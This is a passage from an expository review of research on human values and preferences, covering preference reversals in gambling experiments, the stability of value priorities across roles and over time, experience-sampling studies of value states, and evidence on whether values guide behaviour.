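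One preference can also serve different values. Two of Ruth's colleagues, Omar and Lena, would accept the job. Omar values achievement and wants to prove that he can run a department. Lena values security, and the new post is permanent, while her current contract is temporary. Lena would lose interest if the firm made the post a two-year contract, and Omar would if it no longer involved running the department. To infer values from preferences, a researcher therefore needs to compare several choices that distinguish between the possible values, or ask people for their reasons.

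The calculation for Ruth assumes that her weights exist before she starts to deliberate. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought instead that people assign weights to their reasons as they decide. If he was right, Ruth may not know how much achievement matters to her, compared with her father, until she has decided about the job.

### Preferences that depend on the question

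Psychologists have good evidence that people's preferences can depend on how they arrive at them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a likely small win, and the other offered an unlikely large one.

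Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe a typical pair of bets. The likely bet gave a 0.97 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise. The long shot gave a 0.31 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. The two are worth nearly the same on average, about $3.85 for the likely bet and $3.93 for the long shot.

People who chose the likely bet often put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic had one male student choose between bets and price them three times, with the bets in points.

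| | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35 in 36 | 11 in 36 |
| Amount to win | 400 | 1,600 |
| Loss otherwise | 100 | 150 |
| Average worth | 386 | 385 |
| Times he chose it | 3 | 0 |
| Prices he gave | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

A bet's average worth is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the chance of losing times the loss. For the long shot, this is (11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150), or about 385 points. The student valued it at up to 650 points and still preferred to play the other bet. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

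He is in much the same position as the stamp collector. Anyone willing to trade at his prices could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the likely bet, which he prefers, and then buy the likely bet back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and would own neither bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by differences in how people price bets and choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss. If they don't adjust enough, the 1,600-point prize leads them to price the long shot too high. When choosing, they have no such obvious starting point, so the chance of winning can count for more.

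The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, but found it again. Even when researchers have pointed out the inconsistency and let people change either answer, most have kept both.

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded from two decades of such findings that people often construct a preference while answering. Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ordering of options. They often don't, and Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if each method of asking produces a different order.

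This does not show that people make up all their preferences. The bets in each pair were worth almost the same on average, so the method of asking could easily change which one people favored, and few people have any practice at pricing bets. Hardly anyone would choose $100 for certain over a 1% chance of $5 and then put a higher price on the 1% chance. Most people who drink tea every morning also already have a preference for tea when somebody asks.

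### What people bring to a question

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein, turned this into a question about what values people hold before a researcher asks about them. His 1991 essay *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* describes two extreme positions. According to the philosophy of articulated values, people have a ready answer to almost any question about what they want, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. According to the philosophy of basic values, people have settled views on the most familiar questions and a few basic values, and they have to work out everything else. Fischhoff also allows for a middle position, in which people have partial perspectives that give them a good start on a complicated question but don't fully answer it.

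Suppose a council asks residents how much extra tax they would pay each year to save a marsh, and one woman says £20. If people have articulated values, she already had roughly that amount in mind. If they have only basic values, she has just worked it out from her love of nature, her dislike of taxes and perhaps the size of the last charity appeal she answered. In that case, she might have said £50 if the council had mentioned that herons live in the marsh.

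Researchers who expect ready answers may read too much into one that the resident improvised. If they instead expect only basic values, they may give too little weight to an answer she settled on years ago, and may even change it by helping her think it through.

*Knowing What You Want* (2011), the online edition of a 1980 essay by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, calls it "an article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions that careful questioning can bring out. For complex and unfamiliar issues, Fischhoff and his colleagues recommend working out an answer with the respondent and admitting that the questioner helped create it, but they don't promise that this will remove every inconsistency. In *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, Burrows and Brown (2017) describe a similar range of assumptions among researchers who ask people about health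 care, which they say lead to very different study designs and often to different conclusions.

Fischhoff's basic values are whatever broad evaluations a person has already settled, and they need not be Schwartz's ten. But Schwartz's values are good candidates, since there are only a few of them and they bear on almost any question. They would then be deeper than preferences in that people have them before a question comes up and use them to construct the preference. This is a hypothesis, though, and people may also improvise their answers to value questionnaires, for example when someone who has never thought about social order rates it a 4.

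### Stable tastes and general attitudes

Many economists would reject the view that values are stable while preferences are formed on the spot. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that underlying tastes are stable and that apparent changes in taste usually have other causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proposed to explain addiction, habits, fashions and the effects of marketing by changes in prices and incomes alone.

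In their account of music, a woman who listens to more and more Bach still has the same stable preference, which is for musical enjoyment. Practice has made her better at enjoying Bach, so each unit of enjoyment takes her less time and money, and she listens more, just as buyers buy more of a good when its price falls. Only her best way of getting musical enjoyment has changed. This closely resembles what Schwartz says about values and the particular choices that express them.

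The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that formal models in which preferences change only because beliefs do are subject to fairly strong constraints, which casts doubt on whether they can represent every change of preference. It also appeals to experience, since children grow out of their favourite activities, and it would be odd to say that a teenager who has abandoned her dolls has merely learned something new about them.

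Some preferences are very general, even if tastes change. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a choice between $800 for certain and an 85% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $850 on average, so anyone who takes the $800 is risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure thing to a gamble of equal or higher average worth. The definition isn't limited to money, so a person could also be risk averse about jobs and surgery.

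Economists often treat patience as equally general. In their standard model, something worth v today is worth v/(1 + r)^t if it arrives after t years, where r is the person's discount rate. At a rate of 5% a year, £100 of benefit in ten years is worth about £61 now. The model applies the same rate to every kind of good, whether cash or dental treatment.

Breadth alone cannot separate values from preferences, because preferences about risk and delay apply in about as many situations as any value on Schwartz's list. The power to justify other choices cannot separate them either, because some preferences also have it. Strohmaier and Messerli describe fundamental preferences as justifying other preferences without being justified by any further preference. If you keep asking people why they prefer something, they eventually reach a fundamental preference and say that they just like it better.

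In practice these attitudes are less uniform than the models suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people discount money and health at different rates, and gains more steeply than losses. It also describes someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. The standard model rules this out because each extra day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Attitudes to risk can also depend on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose the cautious programme when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people certain to die.

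The better test is whether the person regards the thing as desirable. Two investors might keep their savings in identical portfolios of government bonds. One thinks caution is wise, tries to teach it to her children and disapproves of her brother's gambling. She values security in Schwartz's sense. The other is embarrassed by his timidity and wishes he could take more chances. He has a general and perhaps lifelong preference for safe bets, but this does not mean he values security.

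The two theories also differ in how researchers can check them. Stigler and Becker infer stable tastes from behaviour, and they can explain almost any change in behaviour by finding a change in price, income or skill. Schwartz measures values with questionnaires, separately from the choices he uses them to explain. If values are less stable than he supposes, the same people's answers should change more than he expects when researchers ask them again years later or in a different setting.

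## Do value priorities stay the same across situations and over time?

People describe their values differently when researchers ask them to answer as students rather than as sons or daughters, or question them while they are cooking dinner. Whether this means their values have changed depends on the kind of consistency in question, and psychologists distinguish three.

### Three kinds of consistency

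Suppose three teenagers rate the importance of achievement and benevolence from 1 to 6, once as members of their families and once as students.

| | Achievement, family | Achievement, school | Benevolence, family | Benevolence, school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Max | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Differential consistency means that people keep their positions relative to one another. Chloe cares most about achievement and Anna least, both at home and at school, so their achievement ratings in the two settings have a perfect correlation of 1. The same is true of their benevolence ratings, which are highest for Anna.

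Absolute consistency means that a value stays equally important. Researchers usually check this by comparing group averages. These teenagers show no absolute consistency, since the importance of achievement rises from 2 to 5 and that of benevolence falls from 5 to 2.

Ipsative consistency is the degree to which a person's own values keep the same order, regardless of how they compare with other people's. All three teenagers put benevolence first at home and achievement first at school, so the order of these two values reverses for each of them.

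So the correlation can be 1 even if nobody has the same priorities in both places. It can also be low when each person's priorities stay in the same order. If nearly everyone puts benevolence above power wherever they are, small changes in the ratings can still change who cares most about benevolence.

Schwartz uses "value priorities" to mean the order of values within one person, so ipsative consistency is closest to his idea. Much of the evidence across contexts concerns differential consistency instead.

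### The same adolescents at home, at school and as citizens

In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) reported what they believed was the first test of differential consistency in values across contexts. Their first study used answers from 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany, who were in the fifth, sixth, tenth or eleventh grade. This total excludes anyone who gave every item the same rating in at least one context.

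The adolescents rated 12 items, three each for self-direction, achievement, conformity and benevolence. They rated all 12 three times, as a family member, as a student and as an Israeli or German. Each role had its own page, and the order of the roles varied. One item was "as a student, it is important to me to be creative". Daniel and colleagues centred the ratings within each role, so a score shows how much a value mattered compared with the other three.

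Every value correlated positively across every pair of roles. The lowest correlation was 0.21, for Israelis' benevolence at home and at school, and the highest was 0.60, for Germans' achievement at school and as citizens. The paper reports average correlations of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany, though the twelve German correlations in its table average 0.53. It also reports averages for single values. The one for achievement in Germany, 0.64, is higher than any of the three correlations it averages because it is on the Fisher z scale, which statisticians use for averaging correlations. The ordinary average is about 0.56.

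The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two sets of ratings have in common, which is about 18% for the Israeli average (0.42) and 27% for the German one (0.52). If the ratings follow a normal distribution, an adolescent who is in the top half of the group for some value at home has about a 64% chance of also being in the top half at school with the Israeli correlation, and about 67% with the German one. The chance would be 50% if the two sets of ratings were unrelated.

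These numbers look low for something that is supposed to apply across situations, but part of the reason is imprecise measurement. The three items for a value had an average reliability of only 0.65, and unreliable scores can't correlate very highly with anything. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability (strictly, by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities):

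- Israel: 0.42 / 0.65 ≈ 0.65
- Germany: 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80

On this rough estimate, the underlying values share about 42% of their variation across roles in Israel and 64% in Germany. The correlations may be too high, because the adolescents rated the same words several times in one sitting and some presumably remembered their earlier ratings.

Daniel and colleagues argue that context matters because people's answers vary more between roles than between two sittings. Their evidence is mixed. In a pilot, 48 adolescents filled in the same questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their answers correlated at 0.49. This is higher than the average correlation between roles in the Israeli sample but lower than in the German one. An earlier study they cite supports the argument better, since values measured two weeks apart correlated at between 0.66 and 0.88, but it used a different questionnaire.

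Average value priorities also change across situations. Daniel and Knafo found in earlier work that adolescents, as students, gave high importance to achievement and low importance to benevolence. As family members, they stressed conformity, tradition and benevolence, and cared less about self-direction. This is a milder form of the pattern in the table of three teenagers.

### Obedient to whom?

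The second study covered 2,016 adolescents from four minorities: immigrants from the former Soviet Union in Israel and in Germany, Arab citizens of Israel, and Turkish immigrants in Germany. They rated their values in the same three roles and also as members of their ethnic group. Each average in this table is the simple mean of that group's twelve correlations.

| Group | Between family, school and country | Average | Ethnic group with other roles: self-direction and conformity | Ethnic group with other roles: achievement and benevolence |
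|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Israel | 0.21 to 0.52 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Majority, Germany | 0.43 to 0.60 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Ex-Soviet immigrants, Israel | 0.14 to 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.48 |
| Arab citizens, Israel | 0.24 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Ex-Soviet immigrants, Germany | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.41 to −0.23 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Turkish immigrants, Germany | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.44 | −0.37 to −0.32 | −0.06 to 0.47 |

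All the negative correlations are in Germany and involve the ethnic role. They concern self-direction and conformity, except for a negligible −0.06 for benevolence among the Turkish adolescents. Across family, school and country, the minorities in Germany were as consistent as any group in Israel. But a Turkish girl who valued conformity more than her peers did in her ethnic role tended to value it less than they did in her role as a student.

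Daniel and colleagues suggest that conforming to the ethnic culture is an act of independence from everybody else. This makes sense for a value such as obedience, since obedience is always to somebody. The girl may want to please her grandparents and therefore not want to fit in with her German classmates. If so, the value applies in both places but leads her to do opposite things.

The researchers also considered whether the questionnaire's language could explain the difference, since Turkish adolescents answered in German and Arab adolescents in Arabic. They think this unlikely because the ex-Soviet immigrants in both countries answered mostly in the majority language and still differed. They propose instead that Israel encourages immigrants to assimilate while Germany has kept them separate, or that German culture is further from Russian and Turkish culture than Israeli culture is from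 Russian and Arab culture. Two countries are too few to determine which explanation is right. The reversal appears in both German samples and neither Israeli one, so it could also come from a problem with how the German team translated or coded the ethnic items. The result therefore needs the replication that Daniel and colleagues ask for.

Other research suggests that people with two cultures can have two sets of priorities. In *Multiplicity Across Cultures*, Stelzl and Seligman (2009) tested whether first- and second-generation Asian-Canadians connect a separate value system with each of their national identities. Daniel and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can hold conservative values as members of a minority but not as members of the wider nation.

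In a companion paper, *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012) examined how much each individual's values varied between family, school and country. Among 3,497 adolescents, this variation was greater at about 16 than at about 11, and greater among immigrants than in the majority, especially those who had immigrated themselves. The researchers think older adolescents are better able to accept that different people can legitimately value different things. But they compared different children at the two ages, so they did not observe anyone's values becoming more varied.

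### Do people reorder their values for each issue?

In 1996, the psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz made the more radical argument that people construct a value hierarchy to suit each issue, rather than carrying one hierarchy from issue to issue. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, gives their example of someone who opposes capital punishment and supports abortion. This person ranks the sanctity of life above the state's freedom to take it, but below a woman's freedom to choose.

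The example does not require anyone to reorder their values. Someone who believes an early foetus is not yet a person could give life the same weight on both issues and still reach both conclusions, just as Ruth could accept or refuse the job without caring any less about her father.

To show that the hierarchy itself changes, researchers have to ask people about it. They usually measure people's value rankings, get them to think about an issue, and then measure the rankings again. Seligman and Katz had people write an essay about the issue between the two measurements and, according to Daniel and colleagues, found that the priorities people reported changed from one issue to another.

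Differences in how people rank values across issues are hard to interpret, because a person who ranks national security near the bottom for abortion may only mean that it is irrelevant to abortion. Schwartz already expects the relevance of values to vary between issues. Such differences would count against his theory only if values equally relevant to two issues were ranked in a different order for each.

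Two earlier studies, reported in *The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas* (Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist, 1994), gave mixed results. One asked people about values as guiding principles in their lives and for the environment. The two sets of answers related differently to people's views on environmental dilemmas, so the context of the question mattered. In the other study, people with experience of allocating water ranked 16 ethical considerations for five current disputes in Australia, and their rankings were much the same in all five. Perhaps people have something like a hierarchy for each field, which stays the same from case to case.

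Financial interests can change which principles people apply. Heath describes later Australian research by Syme, Nancarrow and McCreddin on what people considered a fair way to share groundwater. When respondents held licences to use the water and a new system threatened their livelihoods, they applied principles that differed considerably from those they endorsed in general.

Heath ran a more controlled test in two studies, with 225 and 284 residents of Victoria, British Columbia. Residents filled in the Schwartz Value Survey and read scenarios in which protecting the environment always conflicted with economic gain. Heath varied whether the resident's own interests were involved, what other people thought, and how soon the environmental damage would come. The second study also varied how soon the economic gain would come. Residents rated how important both values were for each scenario.

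The ratings changed with the situation. The timing of the damage had the most effect, followed by self-interest and then social norms, which mattered only when the decision was public. But residents' general ratings also predicted what they said about each version, and the more strongly they endorsed a value in general, the less the situation affected them. Those who cared little about either value were the most easily swayed. Heath had expected the conflict to make residents who cared strongly about both values attend closely to the details, but they mostly followed their commitment to the environment.

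This fits the idea that a value's importance varies around a general level. Damage that comes sooner may only make the environment more relevant, so the effects of self-interest and social norms are better evidence that importance itself can shift. Even in those cases, residents may have reported what they could defend in public. Strong supporters of a value may be steadier partly because they already rate it near the top of the scale, which leaves them less room to rate it higher.

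How stable values appear also depends on whether people rate or rank them. *Value System Stability in the Mass Public* (Ciuk, 2011) reports a 2010 survey experiment that varied the information Americans received before they rated or ranked political values, including equality and economic security. Small changes in the information affected ratings more than rankings. When the rankings did change, two values swapped places and the others kept their positions.

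Rankings may be steadier than ratings because they are less sensitive. A ranking changes only when one value moves past another, so if someone's rating of equality drops from 7 to 5 and the next value is rated 4, the ranking stays the same. Ciuk's result therefore doesn't necessarily count against Schwartz, who prefers ratings because they allow ties.

### What matters in the last fifteen minutes

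In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) proposed a distinction between value traits and value states. A value trait is the importance a person gives a value in general, while a value state is its importance in what the person is doing at a given moment.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues borrowed the idea from personality research, in which an outgoing person may have many quiet hours. Their 2019 paper, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, explains how traits and states are connected. Someone who values benevolence highly doesn't act benevolently all day. They are more sensitive than others to occasions for benevolence, such as a colleague who looks close to tears, and otherwise the value stays in the background.

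The distinction between traits and states resolves an apparent contradiction in Schwartz's theory, which says that values apply across situations but become active only where they are relevant. A value that applies across situations is a trait, and its activation in a particular situation is a state.

To measure states, the team had 374 people in Poland install an app on their phones. Their average age was 24, and 79% were women. For a week, the app prompted them seven times a day, at random times between 9.30 am and 9.30 pm. Each time, they wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it or had it imposed on them by another person or the circumstances. They then rated nine values from 1 to 4. For personal security, for example, they rated how important it had been to them to avoid danger.

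The participants reported 13,873 acts, an average of 37 each. They classified 9,592 as chosen and 4,254 as not chosen, and left 27 unclassified.

Value states formed the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts for chosen acts, but not for unchosen ones. This bears on Schwartz's explanation of the circle, which is about acts rather than questionnaires: a single act can't easily serve opposing values. Someone who goes climbing because she wants to can pursue excitement at the expense of safety. If her employer sends her up a ladder, the values she rates as important may reflect the job more than any trade-off she has made. If the circle appeared merely because people notice that "respect for tradition" and "an exciting life" describe different sorts of people, there would be no obvious reason for it to appear only for chosen acts.

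The other findings give less support to the idea that priorities are steady. In her doctoral dissertation, *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, Skimina (2020) reports that value states varied more within individuals than between them. The states also differed substantially from the traits in their order of importance. The 2018 paper concludes that the importance of a value state depends more on the situation than on the person's general hierarchy.

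It is easy to read too much into that conclusion, because a state rating combines how much a value matters to someone with how relevant it is to the activity. Most of what people do in a day has little to do with justice. Similarly, a man who gives helping strangers a 1 while he brushes his teeth hasn't stopped caring about strangers.

The questions also differ from those in the usual questionnaires. The item for power through resources asked how important it was to "gain some advantage for yourself". Among the chosen acts rated highest on this item, 12% were eating and 10% were sleeping. Participants were presumably thinking of the benefits of food and rest, which have little to do with wealth or control over others. Some of the gap between the two hierarchies must come from wording like this.

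### Four structures instead of one

The surveys of dozens of countries compared general ratings between people. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) argue in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* that this covers only one of four structures researchers could look for. In the right-hand column, security and stimulation are an example of opposing values.

| | What researchers compare | What opposition would mean |
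|---|---|---|
| Traits, between people | Different people's general ratings | People who care more than others about security care less about stimulation |
| Traits, within a person | One person's general ratings | A person who puts security near the top puts stimulation near the bottom |
| States, between people | Different people's typical states | People who pursue security more in daily life pursue stimulation less |
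| States, within a person | One person's states from act to act | When a person is pursuing security, he or she is not pursuing stimulation |

The values that lead some people to do something more often than others can differ from the values that become more important to people while they do it. Skimina gives the example of religious practice. People who value tradition pray more often than others, but people who value benevolence towards those close to them do not. Comparing people in this way would not reveal that benevolence becomes more important to them than usual while they are praying, perhaps because they are praying for their families.

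Skimina and colleagues consider the last row of the table the most accurate test of Schwartz's idea, because the conflicts he describes arise when one person acts. They collected data three times, five to seven weeks apart, from 449, 293 and 218 adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each time, participants filled in the questionnaire for the 19 values and then reported their value states for a week. All four structures were stable over time and matched the circle to some degree.

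The relations between values can be stable even though a person's priorities may change. For example, security and stimulation could remain opposites throughout someone's life while that person shifted from prioritizing one to prioritizing the other.

### Stability over the years

Even the most reliable questionnaire gives somewhat different results when people retake it two weeks later, which limits what a long study can show. If ratings correlate at 0.75 over two weeks and at 0.60 over eight years, most of the eight-year shortfall from a perfect correlation was already present after two weeks.

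In *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 young Italians from age 20 to 28. The participants largely kept their positions relative to one another, but the averages shifted. For example, conservation values became more important to the group as a whole, and achievement became less important. A person could therefore remain more ambitious than most of her friends while caring less about ambition than she used to.

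The circular structure of values seems to limit how they change. In *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) tracked people's values in four longitudinal studies. When a value became more important to someone, neighbouring values on the circle tended to rise slightly too, and opposing values tended to fall. People who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more.

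People choose many of the events that seem to shape their values. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, studied new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new surroundings early on. The business students had chosen their course because they already held business values, more than they had learned those values from it. The migrants, whose lives had changed in many more ways, showed clearer signs of adaptation.

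Some changes in values partly reverse. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. They reported in 2013 that values that had shifted after the move had partly shifted back two years later.

Ciuk found something similar for a whole country. He compared Americans' rankings of political values in 1994, 2003 and 2005, matching respondents so the groups were otherwise similar. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the order, but only temporarily. Ciuk suggests that the attacks may have made some values come to mind more easily for a time without making people care about them more. Because he compared groups, however, some individuals could have changed permanently while others changed in the opposite direction.

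### Two routes to change

Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, describe an automatic and an effortful route to value change. On the automatic route, a person's surroundings keep activating a value until it becomes more important, without the person deciding to change it. A nurse who moves to a ward where colleagues constantly check one another's work may come to care more about security. On the effortful route, people think about their values and revise them, as someone might after a serious argument with their daughter about money.

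Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can set change off:

- priming, which means cues that bring a value to mind
- adaptation to new circumstances
- identification with a person or group
- the wish to be consistent
- direct persuasion

Priming works automatically and persuasion takes effort, while the other three can work either way. A single cue is unlikely to change values much, because the next situation will bring other values to mind. On this model, change lasts only if the environment keeps repeating the cue or the person keeps thinking about it. This could explain why the effects of a national emergency fade.

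Deliberate attempts to change values have had some success. In his 1973 book, Rokeach described experiments in which he showed students that their peers ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than other people's. These students then ranked equality higher, and the difference lasted more than a year. The technique relied on the students' wish to be consistent, because those who thought of themselves as fair-minded disliked what their rankings implied.

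*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) reports experiments with 142 students in the United States and Israel. Some students did exercises that brought helping to mind and had them argue for its importance. Others did similar exercises about whether personality can change. The first group came to rate benevolence more highly, and in one experiment the increase lasted at least four weeks.

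Four weeks is a short time to test whether a person's guiding principles have changed, and students who have just argued for kindness may feel awkward about rating it low. Still, the results make it hard to claim that value priorities are fixed by adulthood. They also give anyone who wants to influence another person's values a fair idea of how to do it.

### Which claims hold up

The claim that values apply across many situations is well supported. Adolescents could say how much creativity or politeness mattered to them at home, at school and as citizens, and most of the circular structure found in questionnaires also appeared in daily acts. But the claim that values apply in "virtually all situations" is too strong. The phone study left out tradition because its researchers, including Schwartz, assumed that people seldom pursue it in everyday behaviour.

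The importance people give a value changes with their role and the issue, and from hour to hour. But there is good evidence that each person has a general level for each value, which limits how far a situation moves their ratings. Schwartz accepts this view. It is enough to make questions about general values worth asking, but not to predict what a particular person will care about most at a given moment.

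It is harder to say how often people's priorities change order, because nearly all these measures mix a value's importance with its relevance. Suppose the accountant from earlier rated honesty at 6 as an accountant and 4 as a daughter. She might care less about honesty with her mother, or she might have been thinking of evenings when she has no reason to lie. To find out, a researcher would have to compare occasions in both settings when the truth was equally unwelcome, and see what she thought mattered and what she said.

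## Do values guide judgments and actions, or justify them afterwards?

Suppose the accountant tells her mother an unwelcome truth and later explains that she believes in honesty. That belief may have made her speak up, or she may have spoken sharply out of annoyance and thought of honesty only when she saw her mother's reaction. Schwartz calls values guiding principles, so his theory is right only if the first kind of case is reasonably common.

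### From a situation to an act

Psychologists who think that values guide behaviour have roughly this sequence in mind. For example, a mother has written a dull memoir and asks her daughter for her opinion of it.

1. The situation activates one or more values. The question brings honesty to mind, and probably kindness too.
2. The active values colour the options. "I loved it" now looks like a lie, and "I got bored" looks cruel.
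3. The daughter trades the values off, depending on how much each matters to her and how much each is at stake.
4. She reaches a judgment or acts on one. She might praise the chapter about the war and suggest cutting the rest.

The daughter may not notice any of this. According to Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, a value can affect a choice even if nobody makes the connection explicit, but it is unlikely to do so unless something brings it to mind. In one of her examples, people who value loyalty and authority tend to trust the government more, but only when they are thinking about a task that seems relevant to those values, such as defence spending. They show no extra trust in the government's choices about health care.

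The sequence can fail at any step. The daughter might be hunting for her car keys and answer without thinking about honesty, or she might decide to be frank and then lose her nerve. The theory therefore predicts only a weak link between values and actions in many situations, so a weak correlation does not easily refute it.

### Activating a value before people choose

If values guide choices, bringing a value to mind beforehand should affect what people choose. Verplanken and Holland (2002) tested this in *Motivated decision-making* by priming environmental values before people chose between products. The priming led to greener choices, but only among people who considered environmental values central to who they were. In another experiment, making people focus on themselves led those who considered altruistic values central to who they were to donate in line with those values.

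The theory predicts this result, since a cue can hardly activate a value that someone doesn't hold. The result is also better evidence than a correlation because the cue came before the choice, so participants were not just using a value to justify a choice they had already made.

Later results have been less encouraging. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* describes one experiment with a large online sample and one with a sample of the general population. The researchers published their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. They tried several established priming methods and found no strong or consistent effect on values or behaviour, although participants' values correlated with their choices.

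This does not show that values have no influence. The cues may have failed to activate any values, in which case the experiments did not test what active values do. But it is a good reason to be cautious about Verplanken and Holland's results until someone repeats their experiments on the same terms.

A longer intervention seems to have worked better. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994) describes a 1984 experiment in which Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube made a television programme that told viewers about other Americans' values and invited them to review their own. People who watched it without interruption later rated freedom and equality more highly than people in a comparison city. They also had more favourable attitudes towards ecology and black Americans, and gave more money to related organisations.

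The donations are especially useful evidence because they are actual rather than reported behaviour. But people who watched the whole programme may have been more sympathetic to begin with. Kristiansen and Zanna also point out that viewers learned what other people valued and did, so they may simply have wanted to fit in.

### Which everyday acts go with which values?

Most research in this area correlates measures of values with measures of behaviour. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) report three studies of common behaviours that they expected to express particular values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction had moderate links, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence had only marginal ones.

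Social pressure may explain the difference. Nearly everyone helps their friends and follows the rules at work, whether or not they care much about benevolence or conformity, so these acts reveal little about a person's values. Going skydiving reveals more, because people face little pressure to do it.

*Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* reports a similar test of the 19 narrower values. Eleven correlated more strongly with the behaviours meant to express them than with any other set of behaviours. That is far better than chance, but researchers who choose behaviours to match the values being studied can end up measuring the same thing twice. For example, "Celebrated religious holidays" is so close to the definition of tradition that one would expect the two to correlate.

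Skimina and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 paper by using a list of 209 activities, from washing dishes to buying shares, none of which had been chosen for its connection with values. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each one in the past year. Two weeks later, the same people filled in the questionnaire for the 19 values. The researchers centred the value scores and controlled for age and gender.

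| Value | Strongest positive correlation | Strongest negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Following a religious programme on radio or TV, 0.37 | Getting drunk, −0.11 |
| Self-direction of thought | Buying a book, 0.32 | Riding a motorcycle, −0.08 |
| Hedonism | Getting drunk, 0.26 | Reading a sacred text, −0.25 |
| Protection of nature | Changing a habit to help the environment, 0.25 | Downloading music, −0.12 |
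| Stimulation | Getting drunk, 0.21 | Praying, −0.16 |
| Power over people | Getting drunk, 0.14 | Ironing, −0.17 |
| Benevolence (caring) | Writing poetry, 0.12 | Reading a book about fashion, −0.15 |

Some of these results fit the idea of trade-offs. People who value hedonism tend to drink more and practice religion less, while those who value tradition tend to do the reverse. But most of the correlations are weak. Skimina and colleagues found a clear set of related acts for only four values: self-direction of thought, stimulation, tradition and protection of nature. Six more values had faint patterns, and nine had none.

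The list of activities partly explains this result. It included hardly anything that people do at work and no acts of cooperation or conflict, so someone could be devoted to their family without that appearing in the data. The result therefore doesn't show that poetry is the main thing that sets benevolent people apart.

The researchers also combined the ten acts most closely related to each value into a single score. This raised the correlations to between 0.25 (for face and tolerance) and 0.45 (for tradition and self-direction of thought). These figures are inflated because the researchers picked the ten acts using the same data.

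By a rough calculation, if none of the 209 acts were related to a value or to one another, the ten strongest correlations in a sample of 703 would still average about 0.09 by chance. The combined score for those ten acts would then correlate with the value at about 10 × 0.09 / √10, or 0.28. This chance figure would be lower for acts that tend to go together, such as drinking and having hangovers. A correlation of 0.45 therefore probably reflects a real relationship, but one of 0.25 may be due to chance.

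The paper's second study used the phone reports in which Polish participants described the last 15 minutes and rated what had mattered to them. Skimina and colleagues analysed 9,416 acts that people said they had chosen, and picked out those in which a value was unusually important. Pleasure made up 49% of the strong links between values and watching television, achievement 43% of those with studying for school, and personal security 44% of those with travelling by car, bus, train or plane.

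Of the 17 most common kinds of activity, 14 had strong links with two or more values. Sometimes the values were opposites, as when some people linked their work to achievement and others to doing what somebody else expected. A correlation across people can miss this kind of influence. If half the students at a lecture came to get ahead and half came to please their parents, attendance might not correlate with either value, even though all of them came because of their values.

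However, participants rated their values after they had told the app what they were doing. Someone who has just scrubbed the bath may decide that she did it for her family. Her rating could describe her original motive or a reason she thought of only when she was answering the question.

### Stronger values, stronger links

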